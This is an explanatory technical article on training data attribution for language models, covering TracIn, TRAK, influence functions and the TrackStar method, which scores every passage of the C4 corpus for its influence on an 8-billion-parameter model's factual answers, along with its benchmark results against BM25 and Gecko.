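# TrackStar: tracing a language model's answers to its pretraining data

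## Tracing an answer to training data with gradients: TracIn and TRAK

Training data attribution means estimating which training examples were responsible for a model's output. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when a computer adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to better predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. TrackStar is a method for attributing a model's output to this pretraining data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of C4, a corpus of English web text. Most of TrackStar's parts come from two older methods, TracIn and TRAK, and from the statistics behind them.

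Chang and colleagues (2025) began their presentation at the machine learning conference ICLR with the query "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", completed with "Paris". A query here means a prompt together with the completion whose origin someone wants to trace. They wanted to know which of the 365 million passages produced that answer. The top passage on their slide is a short biography that gives David's birthplace in its first sentence, as most people would expect. Other queries in the paper have less expected results. For "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in the city of", also completed with "Paris", the top passage mentions neither Forest nor Paris. It is about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* into 569 animated GIFs.

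Tracing an answer to training data can mean two things. It can mean finding entailing passages, which state or logically support the fact. A search engine can look for these without using the model. It can also mean finding influential passages, which is the aim of both TracIn and TRAK. These are the passages that raised the probability the model gives to "Paris" when it trained on them. A text about another Jean-Baptiste might do this by strengthening an association between French first names and French cities, though nobody can tell that from reading it.

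The direct way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Koh and Liang (2017) rejected this as too slow in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, even though models were far smaller then. Gradient-based methods estimate the influence without retraining.

### The loss gradient

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. For a query, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the completion. The loss is about 1.39 if "Paris" has a probability of 25%, and about 0.69 if it has a probability of 50%. The loss gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest form of training, the computer takes one example, computes its gradient, multiplies it by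 a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. The loss on that example then falls a little.

The same step also changes the loss on every other text, since all texts share the same parameters. Write z for a passage, q for the query, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate. A step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z). For a small move, the change in the query's loss is roughly the query's gradient multiplied, entry by entry, with the move and added up. Hence

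fall in L(q) ≈ η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

where the dot stands for the dot product, that sum of entry-by-entry products. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the passage makes the queried answer more likely. If they point in opposite directions it makes the answer less likely, and if they are at right angles it does nothing.

Suppose a model had only two parameters and the query's gradient were (2, 1). If a passage's gradient is (3, 1), the dot product of the two gradients is 7, so one training step on that passage at a learning rate of 0.01 should lower the query's loss by 0.07. A passage with gradient (−1, 2) has a dot product of 0 with the query's gradient, so it looks irrelevant.

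*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TracIn, tested the approximation on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978, but the network had only 240,000 parameters and the test covered only single steps.

### Influence functions and the Hessian

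A single step is not the whole of training. If a passage pushes the parameters somewhere that suits it but harms thousands of other passages, those others will push back. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning, take this into account. Imagine a fully trained model, give one training example slightly more weight, and let the parameters settle again. How much does the loss on the query change? To a first approximation the answer is

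influence of z on q ≈ ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

up to a constant, and with the sign set so that a positive score means a lower loss on the query. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss. It records how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction.

Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the directions of sharp curvature and stretches the flat ones. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. Many examples hold the parameters in place along sharply curved directions, so one more can hardly shift them, but along flat directions one example can move them a long way while barely raising the loss on the rest. In the two-parameter model, let the curvature be 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The passage with gradient (3, 1) now scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and the passage that looked irrelevant ranks higher,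 with −0.2 + 2 = 1.8.

The correction also changes results in practice. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influence with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, but many of those images turned out to be harmful once the inverse Hessian was included.

The formula is hard to apply to large neural networks for two reasons. First, the Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so no computer can store it, let alone invert it. Second, the derivation assumes that there is a single best setting of the parameters and that the model has reached it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that modern networks usually have many equally good settings, and that developers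 stop training before the model reaches any of them. They therefore interpret the score more locally, as describing how the model would respond to the example if a penalty kept it close to its present parameters and outputs. They also replace the Hessian with an approximation, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which researchers can estimate from many gradients. Adding a small constant along the diagonal of this matrix ensures that it has an inverse.

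### TracIn

TracIn, introduced by Pruthi and colleagues, does not use the Hessian. In its idealized form, each time the model takes a training step on passage z, the method credits z with the resulting fall in the loss on the query. If each step uses a single passage, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training. Passages with a positive total are called "proponents" of the answer, and those with a negative total are called "opponents".

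This ledger is impractical, because one would have to know the query before training began and measure its loss at every step. Pruthi and colleagues make two simplifications. They replace each measured fall in loss with the dot product from the one-step formula. And since developers normally save copies of the parameters at intervals, called checkpoints, they evaluate the gradients only there:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(q; θᵢ)

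Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. Anyone who can compute gradients and has saved a few checkpoints can apply the formula. In a test on the image dataset CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues mislabeled a tenth of the training images and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while the first 20% of the rankings from influence functions and another method each contained less than half. All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the full versions might compare differently.

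Pruthi and colleagues also defend what TracIn measures by comparing it with influence functions, which in effect estimate what would happen without one example. If the training set holds near-copies of that example, the estimated effect is almost zero, even when the model learned the fact from the copies together. Web text contains many near-copies, and TracIn credits each one for its share.

Because TracIn omits the inverse Hessian, it gives full weight to gradient size and to directions that nearly all gradients share. Pruthi and colleagues found that examples the model still got wrong, which have large gradients, appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries, and they filtered these out by hand. TracIn also samples the training run at only some checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, names as a likely source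 of error. Batching is another likely source, because the ideal version of TracIn assumes one example per training step, while real steps average over many (1,024 for TrackStar's models). *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of influence methods, calls this assumption unrealistic.

TracIn also ignores how later updates alter a passage's effect. Each later update multiplies the change made at one step by a factor that contains the Hessian at that point in training, so an estimate of the passage's effect on the finished model has to include these factors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula, with the factors that TracIn's sum omits.

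The same paper also examines TracIn's assumption that models are trained with plain gradient descent. Developers train nearly all current language models with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step by its recent gradients. Pruthi and colleagues had noted that the derivation would need changing for such optimizers. Deng and colleagues left single examples out of single training steps, finished the training, and compared the real effects with the estimates. For the small language model GPT-2, at the highest learning rate they tried, estimates that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the real effects (1 would mean identical order). Estimates that followed AdamW's actual updates had a correlation of 0.73. The method tested was a more elaborate relative of TracIn, so these figures do not apply directly to TracIn, but TracIn makes the same assumption.

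### TRAK

*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRAK, a method that brings back the Hessian in a form small enough to invert. For logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, a well-tested formula estimates the effect of leaving out one training example. TRAK approximates a neural network as a logistic regression so that the formula can be applied to it.

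The first move is to take gradients of something other than the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, TRAK uses the margin function

f = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds. Written in terms of f, the usual loss −log p becomes log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), exactly the loss of a logistic regression. Park and colleagues then treat f as a straight-line function of the parameters near their final values. The network becomes a logistic regression whose input for each example is that example's gradient of f.

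These inputs are as long as the model's parameter list, so TRAK compresses them by random projection. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers and gets a much shorter vector, of 1,000 to 4,000 entries in some of the CIFAR-10 experiments. A classic theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that dot products between the short vectors stay close, with high probability, to those between the long ones. (Pruthi and colleagues had proposed the same trick for TracIn.) With φ for a compressed gradient, and Φ for the table that stacks those of all training examples, the score from one model is

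TRAK(z, q) = φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p(z))

The matrix ΦᵀΦ is the autocorrelation matrix of the gradients. Each entry records how strongly two components of the compressed gradients vary together across the training set. The matrix serves as the Hessian approximation. It has large values in directions where many training examples have large gradients, so its inverse gives those directions less weight. After projection, the matrix has only a few thousand rows, so inverting it is routine.

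The last factor, which Park and colleagues call Q, converts the result from the margin back to the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of f multiplied by −(1 − p), and TRAK drops the minus sign. An example that the model already predicts with 99% probability therefore counts for a hundredth of its margin score, and one at 20% for four fifths. Q thus gives little weight to text the model predicts well, from which it has little left to learn. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this can hide the documents that taught the model a fact. Once the model has learned the fact, it confidently predicts the tokens that state it, and Q shrinks their contribution towards zero. They taught models invented facts, so that they knew which documents were the source, and found that dropping Q consistently improved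 the results.

Park and colleagues average over several models because two training runs on the same data can produce different models just from different random starting points, and no training example explains that difference. They train each model on a random part of the data, average Q and the rest of the formula separately, then multiply the two averages. Using random parts also helps with duplicates, since some models will be trained on only one of the copies. Last, they apply soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero, because they expect most examples to have no real effect on a given output.

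The averaging improves the estimates, but it is also why TRAK takes so much computation. Park and colleagues judged the method by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached 0.355 with 100 separately trained models. Using 20 checkpoints from each of five training runs gave 0.329, so checkpoints can replace most of the extra models. Park and colleagues also compared TRAK and TracIn on CIFAR-10 using scores from datamodels, a method that requires retraining a model many thousands of times, as the standard. TRAK's scores correlated weakly with these, at 0.26, while TracIn's showed no correlation.

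### The obstacle of scale

None of these experiments came near the size of a language model's pretraining. The largest test in the TracIn paper used 1.28 million images and one layer of an image classifier. TRAK's language experiments included a 300-million-parameter model, but they traced facts only to data from fine-tuning, a short additional round of training.

In TrackStar's setting, storing the full gradients would take 8 billion numbers for each of 365 million passages, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers in total. At four bytes each, that is nearly 12 exabytes. The alternative is to recompute the gradients for each query. According to Grosse and colleagues, one such pass over a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as the pretraining itself, which they put in the millions of dollars. TracIn needs a pass for every checkpoint. TRAK in its standard form also needs several models, each trained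 from scratch, and few organisations can afford to pretrain even one large model.

Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, working with models of up to 52 billion parameters, tried two ways around this. The first was to pick 10,000 candidate texts per query by the words they shared with it, and compute gradients only for those. They warn that this biases the results because it misses cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common. In their largest model, many of the most influential texts shared few words with the query. The second was to process many queries in one pass, keeping compressed query gradients in memory while computing the training gradients. This shares the computation among the queries, but any later query requires a new pass, and they could still search only a fraction of the corpus.

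Random projection removes the need for new passes over the training data, since the short vectors can stay on disk for all future queries. But storage needs remain large, because the vectors must be fairly long to give good estimates and the Hessian approximation grows with the square of their length. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) write in *LoRIF* that compressing the gradients from one layer of GPT-2 sixteenfold would require a matrix of more than 80 gigabytes, even though the model has only 124 million parameters. Their method shrinks both the vectors and the matrix. They applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model, but with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about a hundredth of the number of passages in C4.

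Before TrackStar, nobody had applied TracIn or TRAK to the full pretraining corpus of a language model with billions of parameters. Chang and colleagues list three earlier studies of pretraining influence in models of that size, by Grosse and colleagues, Choe and colleagues (2024), and Ruis and colleagues (2024). Each study searched only a small sample of a pretraining corpus and traced fewer than 100 model outputs.

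## How TrackStar scores every passage in a corpus

TrackStar converts each passage and each query into a list of 65,536 numbers. It then ranks the passages by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the query's. Chang and colleagues define the score of a passage z for a query q as the dot product of two vectors of length one:

score(z, q) = Ḡ(z) · Ḡ(q), with Ḡ(x) = G(x) / ‖G(x)‖

G(x) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(x) / √V)

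The same formula applies whether x is a passage or a query. V holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, P is a random projection, R is a Hessian approximation, and ‖G(x)‖ is the length of G(x). The calculation runs from right to left, starting with the loss gradient ∇L(x).

### The loss gradient

TrackStar computes its gradients on the fully trained model. For a passage, it sums the gradients of the loss on every token. For a query, it sums only those for the completion's tokens, so in the query about Jacques-Louis David, the gradient describes how to make "Paris" more likely after the prompt. The gradients cover every parameter except those of the token embedding layer, which turns each token into numbers. Many earlier studies used only a few layers.

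Chang and colleagues also tried TRAK's margin function in place of the loss and found little difference, though the loss did slightly better. The loss also needs no conversion factor. TRAK's factor, 1 − p, differs from token to token, but TRAK applies a single average to the whole passage. Chang and colleagues found that this averaging made the results much worse.

Adding up the tokens can give a relevant passage a low score, because the fact may take up only a few of its words. Yu and colleagues examined the scores token by token in their models with invented facts. One document that had taught the model a fact ranked only 582nd out of 1,000, because the tokens that gave the answer contributed little to its total. In a test of plain gradient dot products, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised the share of source documents found from 1% to 30%. TrackStar cannot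 select tokens this way, because its index stores one vector per passage with the tokens already added together.

Chang and colleagues suspect that adding up tokens also explains some of TrackStar's irrelevant results, because many weak matches can produce a high score. For example, when they asked which passages led the model to answer that *Présent* is in English, the third-ranked passage was a web page that repeats "this entry is only available in", followed by lists of languages.

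### Division by the second moment

Some parameters of a language model have large gradients on almost any text, and they can dominate a dot product whatever the query is about. To correct for this, TrackStar divides each entry of the gradient by √V, where V is a running average of that parameter's squared gradient, called the second moment. The values of V come from Adafactor, the optimizer that trained the models, which keeps this average as Adam does.

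The division has to come before the projection because each number in a projected gradient mixes many parameters, which can no longer be corrected individually. TRAK makes its only correction after projecting.

Because TrackStar divides both the passage's gradient and the query's gradient by √V, their dot product contains a division by V:

Σᵢ ∇ᵢL(q) ∇ᵢL(z) / Vᵢ

where i runs over the parameters. This is the influence-function formula with a very simple Hessian approximation, a matrix with V on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

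Chang and colleagues add that the corrected gradients are more faithful to the training process, since optimizers use the same estimates. That is true of the passage's gradient but not of the score. An optimizer such as Adam divides only the training gradient by √V, so the effect of a real step on the query would contain √V where the score contains V. Unlike TrackStar, Adam also blends in earlier gradients and updates V with the new example, as the formula in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows.

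Whether the correction helps depends on whether the large gradients are misleading. In the blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, Fabian Fuchs tried each step of the formula on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. He measured how often a training image of the same digit as the test image scored higher than an image of another digit. Large irrelevant features in the images reduced this rate from 100% to 72.8%, and dividing by √V raised it to 95.4%. On the original images, dividing by √V lowered the rate from 100% to 95.4%. Fuchs offers these numbers as an illustration, not as evidence about language models.

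### Random projection

The corrected gradient still has about 8 billion entries. TrackStar compresses it with a two-sided random projection, which Pruthi and colleagues had proposed for TracIn. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, W, with m rows and n columns. Instead of flattening W into one long list, TrackStar multiplies it by a small random matrix on each side:

P₀ W P₁ᵀ

P₀ has 64 rows and m columns, and P₁ has 64 rows and n columns, so the result is a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 numbers. Using two small matrices saves a great deal of memory. The 8-billion-parameter model, for example, has weight matrices of 4,096 by 16,384. Projecting the flattened gradient for one of these to 4,096 numbers would take a random matrix with 275 billion entries, while P₀ and P₁ together have 1.3 million.

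Chang and colleagues divide the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four consecutive layers and join the gradients within each block. They keep the gradients of the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, separate from those of the feed-forward matrices, which process each token on its own. Each block has 4,096 numbers for each of the two types of matrix, for a total of 65,536, or about one for every 122,000 parameters. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at this size, but memory limits kept Chang and colleagues from going further.

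Two-sided projection may lose more information than flattened projection. In Fuchs's digit network, where both were feasible, projecting to 144 numbers gave a same-digit rate of 71.9% with the two-sided method and 86.9% with the flattened one.

### The Hessian approximation

Dividing by √V treats each parameter separately, so it misses patterns that involve many parameters. Like TRAK's matrix, R comes from the projected gradients of many examples and captures some of these patterns. Multiplying by R^(−1/2), which statisticians call whitening, shrinks the directions that many examples share and stretches the rare ones.

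A full R would have 65,536 rows and 4.3 billion entries. Chang and colleagues instead compute a separate matrix for each of the 16 groups of 4,096 numbers, which cuts the total to 268 million entries, so computing R^(−1/2) takes much less computation. This approach ignores any correlation between groups.

Influence functions multiply by the full inverse, R⁻¹. TrackStar multiplies both the passage vector and the query vector by R⁻¹ᐟ², and their dot product combines the two factors into R⁻¹. With plain dot products, one could multiply only the query vector by R⁻¹. That does not work when every vector is normalized to length one, according to Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing*, part of the documentation of an open-source attribution library. The length of a passage's vector has to reflect the correction too, so both vectors need it before normalization.

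Chang and colleagues' queries follow hand-written templates, one for each type of fact, such as "was born in the city of:". Part of every query's gradient therefore reflects the template and not the fact. When R was computed from training passages alone, the same passages, which largely imitated the template, kept appearing near the top for many different queries. The template directions are common among the queries but not necessarily among the web pages of C4, so an R computed from C4 does not necessarily shrink them.

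Their solution is to mix in a second matrix, computed from the gradients of the queries:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

R_eval has large values in the directions that the queries share, so R^(−1/2) now shrinks those directions as well. Using R_eval alone would excessively magnify any direction that is rare among the queries. With groups of 4,096 numbers, R_eval also cannot be inverted if there are fewer than 4,096 queries.

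To choose λ, Chang and colleagues list the strengths of each matrix's directions (its singular values) from largest to smallest. They set λ so that the two lists, after weighting, cross at about the 1,000th place. The queries then largely determine how the method treats roughly the 1,000 strongest shared directions out of 65,536, and the training passages dominate the rest. This gave λ = 0.90 for experiments on T-REx, a dataset that pairs facts with the Wikipedia sentences stating them, and λ = 0.99 for C4. C4 passages are longer than the T-REx sentences and have larger gradients, so R_train has larger values and needs a smaller weight. The training passages therefore still dominate most directions at λ = 0.99.

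Whitening can also remove useful information. In Fuchs's digit network, whitening with training gradients alone lowered the same-digit rate from 71.9% to 64.1%, possibly because images of the same digit share broad features that whitening suppressed. The mixed matrix raised the rate to 76.1%.

The mixed matrix also requires a judgement about which directions to shrink. Chang and colleagues call this choice "somewhat subjective" and say that any set of examples could define the directions. As a result, a passage's rank for one query can depend on which other queries are in the set. For arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and story writing, they used R_train alone, which they report slightly lowers accuracy on factual queries.

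### Unit normalization

Finally, TrackStar scales each vector to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on their directions. Without this step, long passages unrelated to the query often rank near the top because their gradients are large. Chang and colleagues note that the step is equivalent to relative influence, an older measure that ranks examples by how much they change the query's loss for a given change in the overall loss.

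TracIn's score estimates how much a passage lowered the query's loss, and one can add up the scores of several passages. Normalization discards the size of this effect and leaves a cosine, which is only useful for ranking passages.

### A worked example

Suppose gradients had only two entries, so no projection is needed. The first entry is large for almost every text, and the second reflects the queried fact. The query's gradient is (10, 2). Passage A, which is long and irrelevant, has gradient (50, 0), and passage B, which is relevant, has gradient (4, 3).

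The raw dot products are 500 for A and 46 for B. Normalization alone does not fix the ranking, because the query's gradient lies mostly along the first entry. The corrections in the table use √V = (10, 1) and an R with 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so R^(−1/2) halves the first entry.

| Stage | Query | Passage A | Passage B | Cosine for A | Cosine for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | (10, 2) | (50, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
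| After division by √V | (1, 2) | (5, 0) | (0.4, 3) | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| After multiplication by R^(−1/2) | (0.5, 2) | (2.5, 0) | (0.2, 3) | 0.24 | 0.98 |

Normalization still matters after the division by √V, when the dot products are 5 for A and 6.4 for B. If A's text were repeated and its gradient doubled, its dot product would rise to 10, above B's, but its cosine would stay at 0.45.

The example also shows that TrackStar's score can differ from the effect of a real training step. An optimizer that divides only the passage's gradient by √V would produce an effect proportional to 50 for A and 10 for B. Training on A would then raise the probability of the answer more than training on B, even though TrackStar scores B higher.

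### The index and its cost

The step that takes the most computation runs once per corpus. Chang and colleagues computed the projected gradient of each of the 365 million passages and saved it in an index. Computing R then takes one pass over the saved data. For each new query, TrackStar computes the query's gradient and compares it with every stored vector, which takes about 24 trillion multiplications. The comparison is exact and covers the whole corpus, without first filtering out passages that share too few words with the query. Because R is applied after the projection, switching to a different set of queries changes R but does not require new passage gradients.

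The index takes up 87 terabytes. This is consistent with four bytes per number, since 365 million × 65,536 × 4 bytes is 95.7 trillion bytes, or 87 terabytes of 2⁴⁰ bytes each. The full gradients would have taken up over 100,000 times as much space. Computing time is harder to reduce, because every passage still needs its own gradient. Bergson's developers estimate that TrackStar needs as much computation as one to two training runs.

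### TrackStar beside TracIn and TRAK

| | TracIn | TRAK | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient used | Loss | Margin function, with a factor of 1 − p for each training example | Loss, summed over tokens |
| Optimizer correction | None | None | Division of both gradients by √V |
| Projection | Optional | Random, on the flattened gradient | Random, two-sided, to 65,536 numbers |
| Hessian approximation | None | From training gradients, after projection | From training and query gradients, after projection, in 16 groups |
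| Normalization | None | None | Every vector to length one |
| Checkpoints | Several from one run, weighted by learning rate | Average over several models or checkpoints | Final checkpoint only |

Most of TrackStar's corrections have precedents; the exception is the mixed matrix. In their ICLR slides, Chang and colleagues match partial versions of the method to earlier work. For example, Choe and colleagues had already combined unit normalization with an R based on training gradients.

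Using only the final checkpoint saves 87 terabytes of storage for each checkpoint left out. But Pruthi and colleagues warned that scores from the final model alone could be noisy, because gradients become tiny once a model has learned its examples. In their digit network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did. TrackStar's gradients may therefore contain little information about facts the model learned early.

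### Later software and smaller indexes

Chang and colleagues published their queries and results, along with a web page for browsing them. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released the first open-source implementation of TrackStar in *Bergson*, a library from the research organisation EleutherAI. One command computes the two matrices, mixes them and scores the training data. According to Bergson's *Trackstar* page, users specify how many components to downweight (1,000 by default), and the program calculates the mixture.

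Bergson lets users save the compressed gradients and search them later, either exactly or with a faster approximate search. Users can also score each passage as soon as its gradient is ready and keep only the score. The second method takes little disk space and makes compression unnecessary, but every new set of queries requires another pass over the corpus.

Other libraries have made the gradient calculations faster. Liu and colleagues report that their library processes data 3.2 times as fast, on average, as its fastest competitor and handles models of up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. Their paper lists TracIn among the built-in methods, but not TrackStar.

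LoRIF, a method by Li and colleagues, reduces the size of the index. It builds on LoGRA, a method by Choe and colleagues that uses the same two-sided projection as TrackStar. In one LoGRA test on GPT-2, loading the stored gradients from disk took 96% of the time needed to answer a batch of queries, so a smaller index also speeds up queries. When a passage's projected gradient is written as a table, multiplying one column of numbers by one row can often approximate it, so LoRIF stores only the column and the row. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the Hessian approximation.

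For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, this cut storage about 20-fold, from LoGRA's 1,639 gigabytes to 81. To measure the quality of the results, Li and colleagues trained the model for one extra step on the retrieved examples. This raised the probability of the model's answer by an average of 0.50 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.55 for LoGRA. When they used part of the saved space for a larger projection, the increase was 0.99 points and the index took up 647 gigabytes.

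Li and colleagues consider their techniques compatible with TrackStar. The techniques would shrink each of TrackStar's 64 × 64 tables from 4,096 numbers to 128, and its 87-terabyte index to less than 3 terabytes. But their large-scale tests used LoGRA's procedure on fine-tuning data, so it is unknown how much accuracy a TrackStar index of a pretraining corpus would lose.

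## Retrieval tests: do the passages found state the fact?

One way to test an attribution method is to check whether its top-ranked passages state the fact in question. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named this task fact tracing and built the first benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They took sentences from T-REx, hid a name in each, and fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 580 million parameters, to fill in the missing names. Their main results cover only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so it had probably learned them from these sentences.

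For each query, Akyürek and colleagues ranked every example that stated the fact together with about 300 distractors, because scoring all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too much computation. The distractors were 100 random examples, 100 examples with the same answer, and the 100 best matches according to BM25. BM25 is a classical search formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight, and does not use the model.

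The measure of success was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first entailing passage. A query scores 1 if that passage ranks first and 0.25 if it ranks fourth. BM25 reached 0.776, while the best version of TracIn reached 0.624. The small candidate sets even favoured TracIn, because more distractors could only have lowered its score. BM25 would have scored the same on the full data, since its strongest distractors were already in the sets.

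Akyürek and colleagues saw two possible reasons for BM25's lead. Real queries share names and phrases with the sentences that answer them, which suits a word-matching formula. The model may also have partly known many of the facts before fine-tuning, which would leave their gradients close to zero (saturation). To remove both effects, they made a second dataset of invented facts with varied wording, in which "entity-4" might also appear as "IV-entity". On this dataset's candidate sets, TracIn reached an MRR of 1.00 and BM25 reached 0.88.

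### Searching Wikipedia and C4

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar without first narrowing the candidate passages. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, and drew 5,415 queries from 1.2 million T-REx facts. To balance common and rare facts, they counted the C4 passages that mention both names in a fact and sampled up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency bands. Every query contains the correct answer, including the 1,592 that the 8-billion-parameter model answers incorrectly.

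Chang and colleagues searched two collections. One holds 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, of which an average of 2.5 entail each fact. The labels come from T-REx's automatic annotations, but they also counted any sentence that contains both names in the fact if it belongs to a summary that states the fact. They acknowledge that this slightly favours word matching. The models were trained only on C4, so they may never have seen these exact sentences.

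The other collection is C4 itself. It has no labels, so Chang and colleagues used a separate language model to classify whether any three consecutive sentences of a passage supported the fact. They checked 100 passages marked as supporting the fact and 100 marked as not supporting it, and found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. Just over half of the errors were borderline cases.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Recall@10 is the share of queries for which at least one of the top ten passages entails the fact. Gecko is a text-embedding model that turns each text into 768 numbers meant to capture its meaning.

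| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Recall@10, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Recall@10, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | not tested | not tested |

BM25's MRR on C4 is about twice TrackStar's. Even so, TrackStar placed an entailing passage in the top ten out of 365 million for 51.5% of the queries, without comparing any words. BM25 and Gecko also stayed well ahead of TrackStar when Chang and colleagues reworded the Wikipedia queries in two other ways. Exact word matches alone cannot explain the gap, because Gecko does not depend on them.

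TrackStar's MRR on Wikipedia was slightly higher for facts the model got wrong (0.379) than for facts it got right (0.358). TrackStar can therefore find a passage that states a fact the model never learned, so finding such a passage does not prove that the model learned the fact from it.

### Which corrections matter

Chang and colleagues also removed TrackStar's corrections in various combinations and repeated the Wikipedia search:

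| Unit normalization | Division by the second moment | Hessian approximation | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 0.064 |
| Yes | No | None | 0.266 |
| Yes | No | Training gradients | 0.290 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 0.300 |
| Yes | Yes | Training gradients | 0.295 |
| Yes | Yes | Training and query gradients | 0.365 |

Unit normalization makes the largest difference, followed by the mixed Hessian approximation. Dividing by the second moment adds almost nothing once a Hessian approximation is used. In their ICLR slides, Chang and colleagues match the row with an MRR of 0.300 to the version of TracIn that Akyürek and colleagues used. TrackStar's lead over that version therefore comes from the mixed matrix, which suppresses what the queries have in common. Someone tracing a single question has no set of queries to draw on, so the MRR of 0.295 may be a better guide to how well TrackStar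 would work for them.

Normalization matters even more on C4, where passages vary more in length. It raised MRR from 0.003 to 0.252 in the variant that divides by the second moment but uses no Hessian approximation.

### Why TRAK failed

When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 distractors per query, its MRR was 0.401, similar to the published result. Among all 19.6 million sentences it was 0.001. They blame the lack of unit normalization and TRAK's use of a single average in its factor Q. To turn margin gradients into loss gradients, each token t needs its own weight:

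Σₜ (1 − pₜ) ∇fₜ

TRAK instead uses the average probability p̄ for the whole text:

(1 − p̄) Σₜ ∇fₜ

In TRAK's version, a token the model predicts easily counts as much as a surprising one. The single factor cannot correct this, and it ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 across the candidate sentences. In a separate comparison, applying Q to whole examples instead of tokens cut MRR from 0.122 to 0.001.

These figures come from Chang and colleagues' own replication of TRAK, though its results on the small sets suggest that the replication was sound. The failure is also weak evidence about image classification, where TRAK performed well, because the two formulas are the same when each image has only one label to predict.

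### What the proponents contain

Chang and colleagues classified the top ten C4 passages for each query by whether they state the fact or contain the names in it. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in C4, close to 40% of these passages state the fact, and another 40% contain at least part of one of the names. Across all queries, 62% of the passages contain at least part of the answer.

Partial matches are more common for rarer facts. The share of entailing passages also falls for facts with more than 10,000 mentions, partly because some of their queries are faulty, such as "City is located in the following country". Saturation may also contribute, since the model probably learned such common facts early in training.

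The proponents that do not state the fact vary widely. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is about another Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For the query that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader could infer the answer. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage begins "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw", so it matches only the relation. Others seem to be noise. For example, the top passage for the query that Cadillac was formed in Detroit advertises a podcast about comics.

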